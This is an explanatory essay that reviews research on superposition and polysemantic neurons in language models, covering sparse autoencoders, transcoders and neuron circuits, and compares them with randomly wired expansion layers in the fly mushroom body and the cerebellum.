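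They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights and no offsets can do the same task. To detect a pair of features, the readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights follow a standard normal distribution and only this pair is on, the same-sign neurons have an average activation of 0.80 and the opposite-sign neurons 0.33. If only one of the two features is on, both groups average 0.40 and cancel out.

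This is close to what theorists propose for the cerebellum, where a readout learns to pick useful combinations out of a randomly wired layer. But about half of the neurons in this random layer are active at once, compared with 2.8% in the earlier example. Computation in superposition is therefore possible in both dense and sparse layers, so we can't tell from the coding level alone whether a layer is doing it.

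A feature may be readable from a layer's activations even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. For example, a probe (a simple classifier) trained on the activations of a random layer could detect almost any pair of features. Hänni and colleagues warn that the network may also not use some of the features that sparse autoencoders find.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. They derived this limit by counting the bits needed to specify the outputs, which the weights have to hold. If each output can be any pair out of 1,000 features, specifying one output takes about 19 bits. A block in T5-Base has 4.7 million weights. If each could hold two bits, they could specify about 500,000 outputs, or roughly 160 per hidden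 neuron.

This limit is far below the number of features a layer can store without computing anything, which grows exponentially with the number of neurons. It is still far above one feature per neuron, so it leaves plenty of room for superposition. Adler and Shavit give an error-free construction that comes close to the limit, but it assumes that very few features are on at once. When up to $v$ are on, the required network size grows by a factor of about $v\,2^v \log m$. For ten features, $v\,2^v$ is about 10,000. A language model with dozens of relevant features per token would need a different method.

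Whether training finds such solutions is a separate question. In one toy model, 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the training targets had unintentionally mixed the inputs together. The model's advantage over a network that computed only 50 of the functions grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) concludes that a model trained with a loss that raises errors to the fourth power likely does compute in superposition. One plausible reason is that this loss penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, so ignoring half of the functions produces a high loss. Language models are trained with neither loss, so neither result applies to them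 directly.

### The case against superposition among hidden neurons

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical transformer holds features in superposition in the residual stream but not in its hidden MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models close to full capacity, since a model with spare neurons wouldn't need superposition.

Linsefors gives four reasons to doubt that the hidden layer holds features in superposition. First, superposition in both the residual stream and the hidden layer would cause too much interference. Second, the residual stream needs compression much more than the hidden layer does. Third, correcting the errors that superposition causes is probably not worthwhile. Fourth, VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that splits a model's weights into simpler parts, finds fewer active parts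 in MLP blocks than there are neurons.

The second reason seems right, given that T5-Base has 48 hidden neurons for each dimension of the residual stream they write to. But a greater need for superposition in the residual stream doesn't rule out a smaller need in the hidden layer, since a model may well have a use for more than 3,072 features per block.

The strength of the first reason depends on the third, because interference matters less if the model can remove it with little extra computation. In the deep networks that Hänni and colleagues construct, every computing layer needs another layer to clean up its errors. If a transformer did this with whole blocks, half of them would be unavailable for anything else, although a single block could perhaps do some computing and some cleanup.

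Hänni and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, as weak evidence that models correct errors. In the experiment, small changes to the activations barely affected the output. This is even weaker evidence about hidden neurons, since a model that packed features only into the residual stream would also need to correct errors.

The VPD result is the most direct of the four, but it depends on how well the method finds parts that a model rarely uses. A part that matters for one token in ten million is easy to miss, and rare features are the most likely to be in superposition.

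A language model doesn't need a separate feature for each fact. It could combine neurons for "Canada" and "capital city" to produce "Ottawa" without a separate direction for that fact, and reuse the same neurons in other combinations for other facts. This could answer one objection to Linsefors, which is that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons.

### Interference in a trained language model

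Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons.

The researchers calculated the direct effect of every input token on the score of every possible next token. These roughly 16.8 million effects, called virtual weights, all pass through the 256 dimensions of the residual stream. Two matrices with only about 2.1 million weights in total determine them, so the effects can't all vary independently. A useful connection between one pair of tokens can create a useless one between another pair.

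In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

Turner, Wu and Batson extended the analysis to the whole model, which gave about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of actual weights. For the MLP block they used a transcoder, a network with 4,096 units trained to produce the block's output from its input. They estimated how much each virtual weight affects the model's predictions and removed those with the smallest effects. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats.

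A large connection is therefore not always useful. In a sample of the virtual weights, just under half improved the predictions on average. Nearly all of those with the largest effect on the predictions were helpful, which makes sense because training does little to correct a harmful connection that hardly affects the output.

The study is good evidence for interference in a real but tiny language model. However, the "utions" connection bypasses the MLP block, so it shows features packed into the residual stream, which Linsefors also expects. Turner, Wu and Batson didn't test whether hidden neurons hold features in superposition. They assumed that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and used the transcoder to avoid that problem.

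### Making activations sparser

If superposition spreads each feature over many neurons, one might expect to prevent it by letting fewer neurons be active. A team at Anthropic tried a mild version of this in 2022 by replacing GELU with a function called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i \cdot \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The fraction makes neurons compete. If four neurons have dot products of 5, 1, 1 and 1, their activations are about 4.74, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, so the strongest is almost unchanged. If all four have a dot product of 1, each activation is 0.25. How much each neuron is suppressed depends on how active the others are, as it does with inhibition from the fly's APL neuron.

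The team compared ordinary models with SoLU models at five sizes, from one to 64 layers. For each size, evaluators saw text that strongly activated 60 neurons from each kind of model, without knowing which kind a neuron came from. They could quickly think of a plausible meaning for 35% of the neurons in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models.

However, a model with SoLU alone performed only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. This would be expected if the ordinary models had relied on superposition and SoLU had removed some of it, but a less suitable activation function could also lower performance for other reasons.

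An extra normalisation step after SoLU restored performance and kept the gain in interpretability. But normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so when no neuron is strongly active, it amplifies the small activations that SoLU had suppressed. The team suspected that some features had moved into patterns of these small activations. Looking only at strong activations would miss these features, so SoLU may have made the models harder to understand fully, even while making some of their features easier to understand.

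*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a more extreme attempt, in which only one hidden neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, because a feature can't be a pattern across several neurons, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things.

Their explanation uses one neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

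A neuron may be polysemantic only because the model has too few neurons to give every useful distinction its own, so polysemanticity does not prove superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not give every neuron in a language model a single meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders as expansion layers

Instead of changing the model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an ordinary one. The model had one layer with 512 hidden neurons, and one of these responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If $a$ is the list of 512 activations for a token, the autoencoder computes

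$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad a \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

The list $f$ is longer than $a$, and each entry of $f$ measures how strongly one learned feature is present. The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the space of hidden-neuron activations, $W_e$ holds the input weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are offsets. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing $a$ plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of $f$, which keeps most of them at zero. The team used eight billion activation vectors and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features, eight for each neuron.

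These features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. A rater scored examples of both without knowing which was which, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented. More recent work is more favorable to neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in a well-known image model.

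Finding 4,096 interpretable features among 512 neurons is consistent with superposition in the hidden layer but doesn't prove it. Researchers choose the number of features in advance, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with anywhere from 512 to 131,072. An autoencoder can also split one broad feature into several narrow ones, or give a combination of neurons its own unit because that combination is common. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of the effective number of features, calculated from an autoencoder's activations. This is better than counting the autoencoder's units, but it still depends on what the autoencoder has learned.

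In some ways, a sparse autoencoder resembles the brain's expansion layers more than an MLP block does. It expands its input by a factor of eight or more, and the largest version reaches a factor of 256, well above those of the fly and the cat. A training penalty, separate from the task itself, also keeps its activity low, much as thresholds and inhibition do in the brain.

A sparse autoencoder differs from the cerebellum mainly in its readout, which learns to rebuild the autoencoder's own input, while a Purkinje cell learns a new response from a teaching signal. A transcoder is closer to the cerebellum here because its readout learns to produce something other than its input. The transcoder that Turner, Wu and Batson used also has 16 units per input channel, about the same as the fly if each projection neuron counts as a channel.

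| Wide layer | Units per input channel | Input weights | What the readout learns to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, hidden layer | 4 | Learned | An update to the residual stream |
| Sparse autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues | 8 (up to 256 in other versions) | Learned | A copy of its own input |
| Transcoder, Turner, Wu and Batson | 16 | Learned | The output of an MLP block |
| Granule cells, cat | about 29 | Largely fixed | A Purkinje cell's response |

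Neither kind of artificial network has the brain's largely random input weights. Training shapes each unit of an autoencoder to match a pattern that recurs in the data, so its units are more like those with Hebbian weights in Babadi and Sompolinsky's model. There are far more odours than the fly has glomeruli, so odours also share channels. But each odour doesn't need its own Kenyon cell, because the output neurons only need the patterns of Kenyon cell activity to be distinct.

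## Whether single units carry one meaning

Several studies from 2026 suggest that most hidden neurons in the language models tested respond to things that belong together, unlike a fly's Kenyon cells, most of which respond to arbitrary mixtures and leave clear meanings to appear only in the readout. About 200 hidden neurons can account for a simple piece of grammar. But the share of neurons with a single meaning depends on what counts as one meaning and on whether weak activations are included. When researchers retrain a model from a different random start, only a few percent of its neurons reappear.

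### What random wiring predicts

A Kenyon cell's response depends on which seven or so glomeruli it samples. These are mostly random, so there is no reason for them to match a useful category such as ripe fruit. Categories appear one step later, where dopamine adjusts the synapses onto the output neurons. Parnas and colleagues describe one output neuron, MBON-α′3, that responds to new odours but not to familiar ones, and responds less to a new odour if it resembles a familiar one. "New odour" describes this neuron briefly and accurately, but the best description of a Kenyon cell that feeds it might be a list of seven glomeruli and a threshold.

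A Kenyon cell's responses may not look random even if its inputs are a random mixture. Odours that excite similar receptors also activate similar sets of Kenyon cells, so the odours that most excite one cell may well be chemically related. A shared theme among a unit's strongest inputs is therefore only weak evidence that learning gave the unit its meaning.

A unit that mixes inputs can also represent a single concept. Suppose a unit has one input that is on for Canada and another that is on for capital cities. With a high threshold, the unit is active only when both inputs are on, so it roughly represents "capital of Canada". With a low threshold, it is active for anything Canadian and for any capital city, and someone looking at its top examples would call it polysemantic. Kenyon cells and granule cells usually need several inputs at once, so they are closer to the high-threshold unit.

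Hidden neurons in an MLP layer can come to respond to less arbitrary combinations of inputs than Kenyon cells do, because backpropagation adjusts their input weights according to how useful their outputs would be. If a neuron's output makes "John" more likely as the next word, training makes the neuron respond more strongly to text where "John" does come next. It is unclear how a Kenyon cell's input synapses could learn this way.

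### Single cells in flies and cerebellums

In *Testing Odor Response Stereotypy in the Drosophila Mushroom Body* (2008), Murthy, Fiete and Laurent tested whether individual Kenyon cells have a fixed role. They used a genetic marker to label a small group of Kenyon cells in each fly and recorded how these cells responded to odours. The responses varied from fly to fly as much as those of other Kenyon cells, whereas they should have been more alike if the marker had picked out cells with a particular role. By contrast, researchers can find the projection neuron for a given glomerulus, one step earlier in the pathway, in any fly and expect similar responses.

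The wiring has some biases. Besides the tendency of food channels to converge, Parnas and colleagues report that some projection neurons connect to more Kenyon cells than chance predicts and others to fewer. Models predict that these biases make certain odours easier to learn about and help flies generalise between odours from similar natural sources. In insects, mice and humans, two odours produce similar neural activity if few metabolic steps separate their molecules, and chemical structure predicts this similarity less well. A Kenyon cell that combines several food channels might therefore respond to something close to a natural category without having been designed or trained to do so.

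The evidence is divided on whether single granule cells in the cerebellum mix different kinds of signals. In *Convergence of Pontine and Proprioceptive Streams onto Multimodal Cerebellar Granule Cells* (2013), Huang, Sugino and colleagues traced the inputs of single granule cells in mice and found that some received both signals about the position of the upper body and signals from the pontine nuclei, which relay information from the cerebral cortex. In *Sensory Transmission in Cerebellar Granule Cells Relies on Similarly Coded Mossy Fiber Inputs* (2009), Bengtsson and Jörntell stimulated the skin of cats and found that the inputs to a granule cell tended to carry similar signals. The two studies examined different pathways in different animals, so both findings could be correct for the cells examined.

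A cell that receives inputs from different sources may still be easy to describe. If it needs both inputs to fire, it might signal something specific and useful, such as that the arm is in a certain position while the cortex is sending a command to move it. Anatomical tracing alone can't show whether the cell needs both inputs or responds to either.

### The earlier case against neurons

Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought hidden neurons were mixtures too. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect over 100 features of text from the activations of only a few neurons at a time. In the early layers, they found many features spread over combinations of polysemantic neurons. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the text.

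In the same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the search in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL and asked it to describe what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. According to Cammarata, who started the project, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The method couldn't determine whether a low-scoring neuron had no simple meaning or GPT-4 had failed to find it.

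A 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Shone and Dunlap, also gave evidence that descriptions of neurons were unreliable. A neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset used to look for it. By late 2023, Anthropic (2023) had concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The simplest is that features don't line up with neurons. Suppose one feature activates two neurons by 0.7 each, and another activates the first by 0.7 and the second by −0.7 (gated blocks allow negative activations). Each neuron responds to both features, so each looks polysemantic. But the feature directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and there are no more features than neurons.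 The two neurons together represent each feature, and a readout could recover each one perfectly.

### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

If features were spread over neurons like this on a large scale, explaining even a simple behaviour would take a great many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this with subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and measured how much higher it scored "are" than "is". They paired each sentence start with one of the opposite grammatical number, such as "The parent". They used four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. For each pattern, they chose the neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on another 40.

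They scored every hidden neuron by its estimated effect on the preference and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then fixed every other hidden neuron at its average activation. If $m(M)$ is the preference in the full model, $m(C)$ the preference when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when every neuron is fixed at its average, then (averaging each over the test sentences)

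$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

If the right verb scores 4 points above the wrong one in the full model, 0 in the fully fixed model and 3.8 in the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit fixed and everything else working. It should be near zero, because the behaviour should disappear without the circuit.

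A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures. That is about 0.04% of the 458,752 hidden neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, or slightly less, because a neuron that matters at two places in a sentence is counted twice. The circuit was about as small as one built from the units of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model, and tests on two sizes of Gemma 2 gave broadly similar results.

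Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they tested the block's output instead of its hidden neurons. Each output entry is a weighted sum over all 14,336 hidden neurons in the layer, so there is little reason for any one entry to correspond to a feature. Circuits built from output entries were about 100 times as large as those built from hidden neurons. The remaining gap came from how researchers estimated each neuron's effect. The usual method averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences, which is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a method that treats the nonlinearities as fixed and needs only one pass.

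The result rules out the most extreme kind of mixing, in which the difference between singular and plural would be a random direction across all the model's hidden neurons. If the weights in that direction followed a bell curve, the 200 largest would account for only about 0.6% of its squared length, so a circuit of 200 neurons would have almost no effect.

But a small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has one meaning. A fly's memory of an odour also depends on a small circuit, since only the 100 to 200 Kenyon cells that respond to the odour change their output synapses, but each of those cells also responds to other odours. The circuit in Llama is a far smaller share of its layer, but Llama also has far more to represent. If the model could make a million distinctions and a neuron took part in 0.04% of them, that would be about 400 distinctions, and the experiment doesn't show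 whether they are related.

The 200 neurons also account only for what differs between the paired sentences. Fixing a neuron at its average preserves what the sentences have in common, such as being in English and needing a verb next. So 200 neurons can be enough here, although the same model needs about 221,000 per token to keep its accuracy on standard tests.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that a city is in. Within the circuits for these questions, they found small groups of neurons for particular steps, including one for getting from the city to its state. Changing these groups changed the answer. This is better evidence of meaning than the size of the circuit, although the meaning belongs to a group of neurons and not to each one.

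### How many jobs a neuron has

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata makes a stronger claim about single neurons. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

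A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In a gated block, the up value can take either sign, so the same neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. The two poles can respond to different inputs, and the audit counts them separately, so a neuron with a clear role at each pole passes twice even if the roles are unrelated. If each pole had an independent 10% chance of failing, about 19% of neurons would have at least one failing pole.

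The percentage also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of that period. It has one meaning if only strong activations count, but several related meanings if all of them do. Cammarata acknowledges this and prefers not to standardise the threshold across neurons. A common method is to examine each neuron's top activations by percentile, but if a neuron responds strongly to only one token in 10,000, 99% of its top 1% of activations would be weak.

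Weak activations may matter more than this example suggests. Tigges and colleagues found that removing them does little damage on average, but losing a feature that appears once in a million tokens would barely change the average. In Anthropic's SoLU models, strong activations became easier to interpret, but the team suspected that some features had moved into weak ones.

Cammarata's main proposal is that different things share a neuron because it grows during training by branching out from what it already detects. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected unrelated things, but watching it during training reveals the link. If superposition is the reason for the sharing, the things should be unrelated, because the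 model packs together whatever rarely occurs together.

This would be a difference from Kenyon cells, whose inputs have no such history. But a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, and a rater who expects a link may find one. A useful control would be to present functions from two randomly chosen neurons as if they belonged to the same neuron, and count how often raters find a plausible connection. Without this control, it is hard to judge the estimate that about 97% of neurons in a few closely studied sets are not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata notes that these samples were small and treats all the percentages as rough guides.

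The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an image model that provided some of the first examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of them were. The model's size and training data stayed the same, which makes this case stronger than the audit. In the original model, a car feature had seemed to spread into dog neurons, which researchers took to be superposition. Cammarata argues that no later neuron reads that combination, so the model wasn't storing the car there. This doesn't settle what happens in language models, which represent far more varied things.

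*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports mixed reactions to the essay from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His objection is compatible with the 90% figure, because one can know what each of several hundred thousand neurons responds to without understanding how the model combines them. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

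inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure but had not published it by the end of November 2026.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

In the technical paper that followed the essay, Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by their role in the network. For each activation, they trace which earlier units caused it and which later units used the result. They then cluster these small circuits and call each cluster a mode. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, and neurons with multiple modes had only a few. They also say that some neurons are polysemantic.

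Grouping by role gives a less subjective count than asking whether two pieces of text seem related, but the count can differ from what a reader would expect. Two unrelated kinds of text might count as one mode because they activate a neuron through much the same circuit, and one topic might count as two modes because it activates the neuron through two different circuits.

Rare modes are also easy to miss. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. If a second mode made up 1% of a neuron's strong activations, 25 random examples of them would miss it 78% of the time. The fly recordings have the same weakness, since a cell tested with ten odours can look more specific than it is.

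Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Using a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the neuron was strongly active, activations simulated from its description could replace the real ones and undo 73% of the damage from removing the neuron. This is a percentage of the damage that could be undone at all.
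- Agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in the American West" would separate most of the passages. A harder test would use near misses, such as text about Utah. The simulation is more demanding because the description has to give the right activation strength at each token, and errors affect the model's predictions. Writing new text is also a good test, because a description that only summarised past examples might not help an agent write new ones.

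Together, these tests are much better evidence than a rater's impression of a neuron's top examples. They also suggest that the 1.7% figure from 2023 was low partly because the tools were weak, although the newer work studied a different model and used different measures.

It is unclear how well the descriptions hold up on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that Goodfire's results depend on which documents it used, and that safety researchers most need explanations that work in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing the descriptions on several kinds of text, including nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation of a neuron should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.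 Explaining that a neuron represents Colorado would not meet this standard if the prompt is about Colorado.

### What a neuron adds

Most of this work starts with what activates a neuron, but Shone and Dunlap look mainly at what a neuron contributes when it is active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 adds the token "John" in text about both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. An automated description based on its activations didn't mention "John".

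In tests that switched neurons off, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases at most. That rate applies to single occasions, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector, but that vector can raise the scores of several words, and which of these matters may depend on the context. The same neuron could contribute one concept in a recipe and an unrelated one in a legal contract without ever contributing both at once.

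The contrast with the fly is still large. Suppose that a fly learned 20 odours, some paired with a reward and some with a shock, and that each activated an independent 6% of its Kenyon cells. About 69% of the cells active for any one odour would also be active for at least one of the other 19. The output synapses of these shared cells would carry traces of unrelated memories, and the fly would have to rely on the rest of the pattern to tell the odours apart. The real overlap depends on how similar the odours are, but the mushroom body normally stores memories in overlapping sets of cells.

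Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. An MLP block's output goes to many later layers, so a neuron could hardly have one meaning if its output had a different meaning in each layer. They also found that one usually has to change many neurons before the model gets a factual answer wrong, and that these neurons mostly represented related concepts. So a fact can be spread over many neurons that each have their own meaning. In the fly, a memory is also spread over many cells, but the cells have little in common apart from responding to the same odour.

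If single neurons have clear meanings, they should be useful without further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in openly available models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The researchers selected these neurons for the purpose, so the results don't describe a typical neuron.

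A trained classifier is a learned readout, much like a mushroom body output neuron. It usually detects harmful text better than a single neuron does, which suggests that some of the relevant information is in other neurons or in combinations of them. There is more direct evidence for combinations in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025), which builds each feature from a small group of hidden neurons that tend to be active together. These features steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than sparse autoencoders did, and related features often shared some neurons.

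If a neuron contributes something that several related features share, it can have a clear but broad meaning, and the neurons active alongside it can supply the details. This may explain why single neurons and groups can both seem like the right unit. Linsefors, who expects no superposition among hidden neurons, also expects models to reuse neurons in different combinations. A randomly wired layer also allows combinations, but the activity of a single cell in it gives very little information about which combination is present.

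### Whether the same neurons reappear

Comparing two training runs of the same model is the closest equivalent to comparing two flies. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different sets of random weights. Over 100 million tokens, they measured how closely each neuron's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the other models. Only 1–5% of neurons had consistent counterparts across models. These neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a small number of families.

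If Kenyon cells were wired at random, each sampling seven different glomeruli out of 51, a fly with 2,000 of them would have about a one in 58,000 chance of containing a cell that samples the same seven glomeruli as a given cell in another fly. The closest match would usually share four of the seven. Real wiring is somewhat biased, so close matches should be a little more common, but exact ones would still be very rare.

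The GPT-2 number compares responses and the fly number compares wiring, so they are not on the same scale. Comparing responses in flies would require many more odours than the seven used in existing recordings. Seven odours allow only 128 patterns of response and no response, so many cells in any two flies would match by chance. The GPT-2 comparison used 100 million tokens to tell neurons apart.

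Parnas and colleagues report that if one pair of odours produces more similar activity across the Kenyon cell population than another pair in one fly, the same is usually true in other flies. The theory of random expansion predicts this, because the expected overlap between two responses doesn't depend on the particular random weights in a layer. The same odours can therefore produce similar responses to each other in two flies even if the flies' individual Kenyon cells don't correspond.

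Hidden neurons aren't arbitrary in the same way just because few of them recur across models. When Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. All the versions were broadly interpretable, but a neuron for sports cars in a large model would have no exact counterpart in a small one. The GPT-2 models trained from different random weights might also have divided the same subject matter differently, so that a neuron for all of Colorado in one run corresponds to several narrower neurons in another.
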